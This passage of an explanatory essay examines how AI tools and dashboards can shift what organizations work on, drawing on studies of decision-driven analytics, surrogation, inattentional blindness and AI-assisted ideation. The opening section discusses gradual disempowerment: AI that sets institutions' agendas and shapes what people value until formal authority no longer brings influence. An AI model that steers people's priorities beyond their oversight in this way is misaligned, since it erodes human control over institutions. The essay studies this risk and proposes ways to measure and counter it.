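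Approval after the fact is weaker evidence of legitimacy, because an AI that sets people's agendas for years may also change what they think is important. Parents, teachers and newspapers can do the same, but the AI's influence would be on a larger scale, since no newspaper has ever advised most of a country's institutions at once.

### What would show a real loss

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly, at least for military AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. That share would measure delegation, but a company might delegate more every year and still be able to take back any decision. They list the difference between helpful AI and AI that displaces human influence as a research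 question.

The observations in this table would be more telling, provided that researchers could rule out the simpler explanation beside each.

| Observation | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|
| Officials who get different AI shortlists recommend different policies, and rarely add options of their own | Each shortlist already contained the best options |
| When the AI is unavailable, staff can't draw up an agenda that they could have drawn up before | They stopped practicing but could relearn quickly |
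| Organizations where people choose the problems keep losing business to those where AI does | They were worse run in other ways |
| Problems drop off the agenda as institutions come to need the affected people less | The problems became less serious |
| A board or legislature votes to take back control of an agenda, and nothing changes | The change is slow but under way |

A failed attempt to take back control of the agenda would be the strongest sign that people had lost it, because it would show that formal authority no longer brought influence. One failure wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent, but repeated failures in different countries, by people who clearly wanted the change and had the legal power to make it, would be hard to explain any other way.

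To measure how AI changes what organizations work on, researchers would need to start recording agendas before AI has a large part in setting them. Researchers who wanted to measure how dashboards changed the news found that few newsrooms still worked without them. If most ministries and companies soon have AI proposing their priorities, nobody will be able to find out what they would have worked on without it.

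## How can an organization keep hold of its own questions?

An organization that records its agenda can find out later what changed. But it would have to change how it buys and uses its tools to stop the weight on speed from drifting or project C from going missing. There is plenty of advice on how to do this but much less evidence that it works.

### Define the decision first

Marketing professors Bart de Langhe and Stefano Puntoni think most companies start with the data they have and look for a use for it. In *Leading With Decision-Driven Data Analytics*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, they recommend starting with the decision instead. Managers first list many possible actions and narrow the list to a few. They then work with data scientists to determine what they would need to know to rank those actions, and collect that data before choosing. If they would make the same choice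 whatever the data showed, they shouldn't collect it.

Their example is RollingBoulder, a disguised media company that sells annual subscriptions. It used a model to predict which customers would cancel or fail to renew, and sent those customers a thank-you gift. But the company needed to know how much a gift would change a customer's chance of leaving, and its existing records couldn't show that. It ran a randomized trial and found that gifts made the customers least likely to leave even more loyal, but drove away more of those most likely to leave.

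An accurate model can produce this result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 40% of high-risk customers leave if they get no gift and 44% leave if they get one, while for low-risk customers the rates are 10% without a gift and 6% with one. Sending 1,000 gifts to the high-risk group loses 40 customers who would have stayed, and sending them to the low-risk group saves 40. The model ranked everyone's risk correctly, but the company still did harm by acting on that ranking. The case, though not the numbers, comes from a paper by the marketing researcher Ascarza, who argues that companies should choose customers by how well they will respond to an offer, according to the American Marketing Association (2019).

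The INFORMS analytics framework also puts the business problem before the analytical problem, the data and the model. Abramowicz adds seven questions for the decision maker, including who owns the decision, what would show that the team was wrong, and what evidence would change the decision. The analysis is unnecessary if the decision maker can't name any such evidence.

Neither article reports a trial of its own method. Abramowicz cites a survey in which the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. She blames poor framing, but other causes could explain the rise. RollingBoulder's trial shows that the company had been asking the wrong question, but not that the three steps reliably lead companies to the right one.

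Cutting the list can also remove an important option. De Langhe and Puntoni imagine RollingBoulder's customer relationship manager dropping the option of better articles because articles are outside her responsibilities. If customers are leaving because the articles have gotten worse, even an excellent answer about gifts will not address the cause.

### A gorilla in the data

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, offer some evidence against settling on a question too early. They gave students a made-up dataset containing the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. They asked some students to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps, and to report anything else they could conclude. They asked the other students only what they could conclude. A plot of steps against body mass index showed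 a picture of a gorilla waving.

Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to discover the gorilla. But their figure of 4.8 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood. According to the counts in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, 9 of the 14 students without a hypothesis (64%) found the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 19 who had one (26%). Students without a hypothesis were therefore about two and a half times as likely to find it.

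With only 33 students, the true gap could plausibly be from about 6 to 70 percentage points. If one more student with hypotheses had found the gorilla, the result would not have been statistically significant. The statisticians Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, who reanalyzed the data for Bayesian Spectacles, calculate that someone who started out undecided should now be about 86% confident that the effect exists. They call the evidence modest and the size of the effect very uncertain. Another 11 students never started the exercise or soon gave up. Students with hypotheses seemed more likely to be among them, so the two groups that finished may not have been comparable.

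No direct replication seems to have appeared, but a similar experiment supports the idea. In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) showed people a rapid series of scatterplots, some of which contained a dinosaur made of green circles. When people had to track a pattern in the blue crosses, 14 of 15 missed the dinosaur if each plot stayed up for one second, and 11 of 18 missed it at two and a half seconds. When they only had to watch for anything unusual, 5 of 20 missed it at one second and 2 of 19 at two and a half. These samples are small too, and an analyst usually has hours to look at a chart. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that people who say they noticed nothing may still have registered something, but a manager can't act on a pattern that nobody reports.

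*The data-hypothesis relationship*, a critique of the gorilla experiment, makes a fair point that finding an irrelevant gorilla is nothing like making a scientific discovery. But the gorilla was relevant to the analysis because it showed that the data were fake. A student who missed it and reported a correlation between steps and body mass was reporting nonsense. Organizations have real data with missing months and duplicated customers, and an analyst who goes straight to the assigned question may not notice these problems.

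### Explore, then decide

Exploring data without a question also risks false findings. An analyst who tests ten patterns that aren't real, at the usual 5% threshold, has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one that looks real. In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher acknowledge this risk and argue that scientists need to alternate between exploring and testing.

Stating expectations before looking at data can help people test them. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, asked 80 people about relationships such as the one between phone use and sleep, and showed them scatterplots that often had too few data points to be reliable. Half the participants first drew the relationship they expected. This group identified the true relationship 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the others. Of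 the relationships this group claimed to find, 47.2% were false, compared with 53.5% for the others.

The design favored the people who stated their beliefs, because the researchers had set the true relationships to match what an earlier group believed on average. Thinking about common sense helps when common sense is right, but in a company where everyone is wrong about why customers leave, writing the belief down might entrench it.

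An organization can follow both pieces of advice by separating exploration from decision. At RollingBoulder, an analyst could spend a week with half of the customer records and no assigned question, plotting everything and listing whatever looked odd. She might notice that customers stop reading months before they cancel. Managers would then define the decision, write down what evidence would change their minds, and test their answer on the other half of the records or in a new trial. Each step is sensible, but no trial seems to have tested the whole sequence. Analysts can also find only what the records contain, which is one reason for firms to combine statistics with customer interviews.

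### Test whether a tool changes people's weights

Buyers normally check whether a tool is accurate. RollingBoulder's churn model would have passed that check, and so would a dashboard that correctly reported the speed of every project. To find out whether the dashboard also changes how much weight speed gets in its decisions, the city agency would need a different trial, based on the experiment that separated people's estimates of risk from their decisions.

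The organization could take 20 pairs of past projects and assign staff at random to see them with or without the dashboard. Some staff would estimate how fast and how trusted each project would be. Others would choose which one to fund. If people with the dashboard chose the faster project more often, even where both groups' estimates were the same, that would suggest the dashboard had changed how much weight they gave to speed. A third version of the dashboard could chart trust instead of speed. If choices swung towards trust, the display would probably be the cause, since the projects would be the same. Staff could also write down any other projects they wanted to consider, which would show whether the dashboard made people less likely to think of C.

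The two-version trial would cost roughly $6,600 in staff time, plus an analyst's time to design it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often people choose the faster project, the agency would need about 385 decisions with the dashboard and 385 without it. One person's decisions tend to be alike, so if each person makes 20, the agency might need closer to 1,500 in total, from 75 people. Another 36 people could supply 18 estimates per pair for each version. If each person took an hour, the trial would use about 110 hours of staff time, at $60 an hour. Detecting a shift half as large would take about four times as many people.

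Running a trial with members of the public costs less than running one with officials. Koonchanok and colleagues paid their participants $5 each, or $400 in all, for an experiment that took 53 minutes on average. But officials may respond differently, as the child welfare workers in Colorado did. A small agency with 15 decision makers could share a trial with other agencies considering the same tool.

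None of the research described so far shows a buyer running such a trial before adopting a tool. The Colorado county came closest by choosing at random which teams saw its risk score. A single trial would miss any drift that takes years, so the agency would have to repeat it, perhaps by hiding the dashboard from a few randomly chosen staff for a month. The result wouldn't settle whether a shift was bad, but it would show the board that it had to decide how much speed should count.

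### Change the display or the metrics

The simplest change is to show competing considerations in the same form. People made about the same choices about the software engineers whether both attributes appeared as numbers or both appeared in words. The agency could therefore put a trust score beside the speed score, or describe both in words if it has no sound way to measure trust. An invented trust score might be worse than none, because people would give it the extra weight they give numbers.

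Evidence is mixed on whether scorecards work better when they include more than financial measures. In *Balanced scorecards, mental models, and organizational performance*, 118 MBA students ran a simulated wireless telephone company. Those given the broader scorecard understood better how the company worked, and the type of scorecard significantly affected the company's long-term financial performance. In another laboratory scorecard experiment, Strohhecker found no significant differences in performance between groups, and participants' knowledge and general intelligence mattered more. Profit is also an odd way to judge these scorecards, because they are meant to keep other goals in view.

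Involving staff has better support, provided they choose the strategy rather than only discuss it. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) calls that choice both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong, because basing pay on several measures also reduced it in the earlier experiments by Choi and colleagues.

Letting managers revise their metrics can also help. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), by the accounting researchers Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang, found that this freedom reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and investing in one thing meant giving up another. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, the researchers explain that having to consider whether a measure is still suitable reminds managers that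 it isn't the strategy. For example, a carmaker that measures innovation by counting new features could add a measure of after-sales service once customers start to care about it.

This experiment tested permission to change metrics, not retiring them. Retiring a metric may do little if people still expect to be judged by it, as at Gawker. Managers who can change their own metrics may also pick flattering ones. A company could reduce both problems by giving each metric an expiry date and having someone who isn't judged by it decide whether to renew it. It could also keep collecting the old figures for a while without displaying them, to see whether anything got worse.

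Wells Fargo made several of these changes. The bank wanted long-term relationships with customers and measured them by cross-selling, the number of products each customer had. Employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. An article in the NZ Herald treats this as surrogation, but sales quotas and bonuses could explain it even if nobody confused the metric with the goal. The bank then dropped its sales goals, stopped paying staff to cross-sell and adopted at least a dozen customer metrics. Because it made these changes together, after a scandal, we can't tell from its experience which one mattered. A dozen metrics may be manageable, but the Welsh hospitals' long list of targets is a warning against adding many more.

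None of these changes would bring project C to anyone's attention. To do that, the agency could keep a list of problems that no metric covers, noting who raised each one and what data would be needed to assess it. Managers would review the list before the dashboard at every quarterly meeting and give a reason for each item they left alone. No trial seems to have tested such a list, and it could easily become a document nobody reads. But it takes very few resources, and the agency could test it by introducing it in half its departments first.

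### Put someone else in charge of the purpose

People who use a tool every day have trouble noticing what it leaves out, and they may have something to lose by admitting it. In *Decisions, not data, should drive analytics programs*, a summary of a talk by de Langhe and Puntoni, Stackpole writes that most data projects are run by data scientists who don't necessarily understand the business. The professors want people who know both the data and the business to take part. This would help RollingBoulder choose a better question about gifts, but the customer relationship manager would still have no reason to bring up the quality of the articles.

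Someone with broader responsibilities than the tool's users could raise questions they overlook. Baseball's league had a similar role when it changed the rules for every club. Inside an organization, this might be a board member or an inspector who doesn't use the tool, whose pay doesn't depend on its metrics, and who can put an item on the agenda without the users' consent. Without that power over the agenda, she could only write reports.

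The evidence for this remedy comes from individual cases, not trials. One case is the errors in Washington's crime records after its review unit closed, but the police department also changed in other ways over the same years. An outsider also has blind spots and knows less than the users about how the work is done. A government with many similar offices could test the remedy by appointing an outsider in some of them, chosen at random, and comparing the problems that those offices and the others took up over the next two years.

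### Write the questions before asking the AI

An AI assistant can suggest questions before a manager has thought of any, so an obvious precaution is for her to write her own first. The closest trials, which are about writing and product ideas, suggest that people should do the early part of the work themselves.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) put one person into a chain of AI writers. When the person planned the story and AI did the later writing and revising, the stories became more varied and remained as creative as those written by AI alone. When the person revised instead, variety rose but creativity fell. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) similarly found that the range of ideas stayed nearly intact when people supplied the ideas and AI refined the wording, but shrank when AI helped come up with the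 ideas.

Effort seems to matter as well as order. *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025) studied 29 people writing with AI. Sessions produced the fewest new ideas when most of them came from the AI, and the most when both the person and the AI contributed. Sessions in which people worked mostly by themselves were a close second. One version of the assistant only asked questions, to make people think, but two participants requested a batch of questions and edited them into prose. The study didn't assign people to lead or follow, so those who led may have had more ideas to begin with.

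A story plan is different from an organization's agenda, and more varied questions aren't necessarily better. Only *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) looked directly at how people state problems, and it found no evidence that language models helped designers reframe them. It used GPT-4o in August 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the result may no longer hold.

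Some researchers have tried having the AI produce work first and then prompting people to question it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people review an AI's plan, with prompts about its assumptions or what might go differently. It examined trust, overreliance and how critically people felt they were thinking. Those outcomes can't show whether people would have chosen to work on something else.

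A company could test whether listing problems before using an assistant helps teams keep their own questions. In *Timing Matters* (2025), some of the 60 participants had to write at least three ideas before using a language model, and the rest could use it from the start. The company could randomly assign its planning meetings to the same two conditions. In the write-first meetings, everyone would spend ten minutes listing the problems they thought the team should work on. The company would then compare how many different problems the teams took up, how many of those came from people rather than the assistant, and, a year later, how useful the work had been. It could also try assistants from several vendors, since *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that product ideas pooled from different vendors' assistants were nearly as diverse as people's.

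Even if writing first proved better, employees might not choose to do it. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity* also found that individuals were, on average, attracted to the way of working that narrowed the group's ideas. An employee who asks the AI first may get a better list, but the company loses the different list she would have written. A manager who wants the wider search will have to ask for it and allow time for it, as with the five teams that all chose the same well-documented project.
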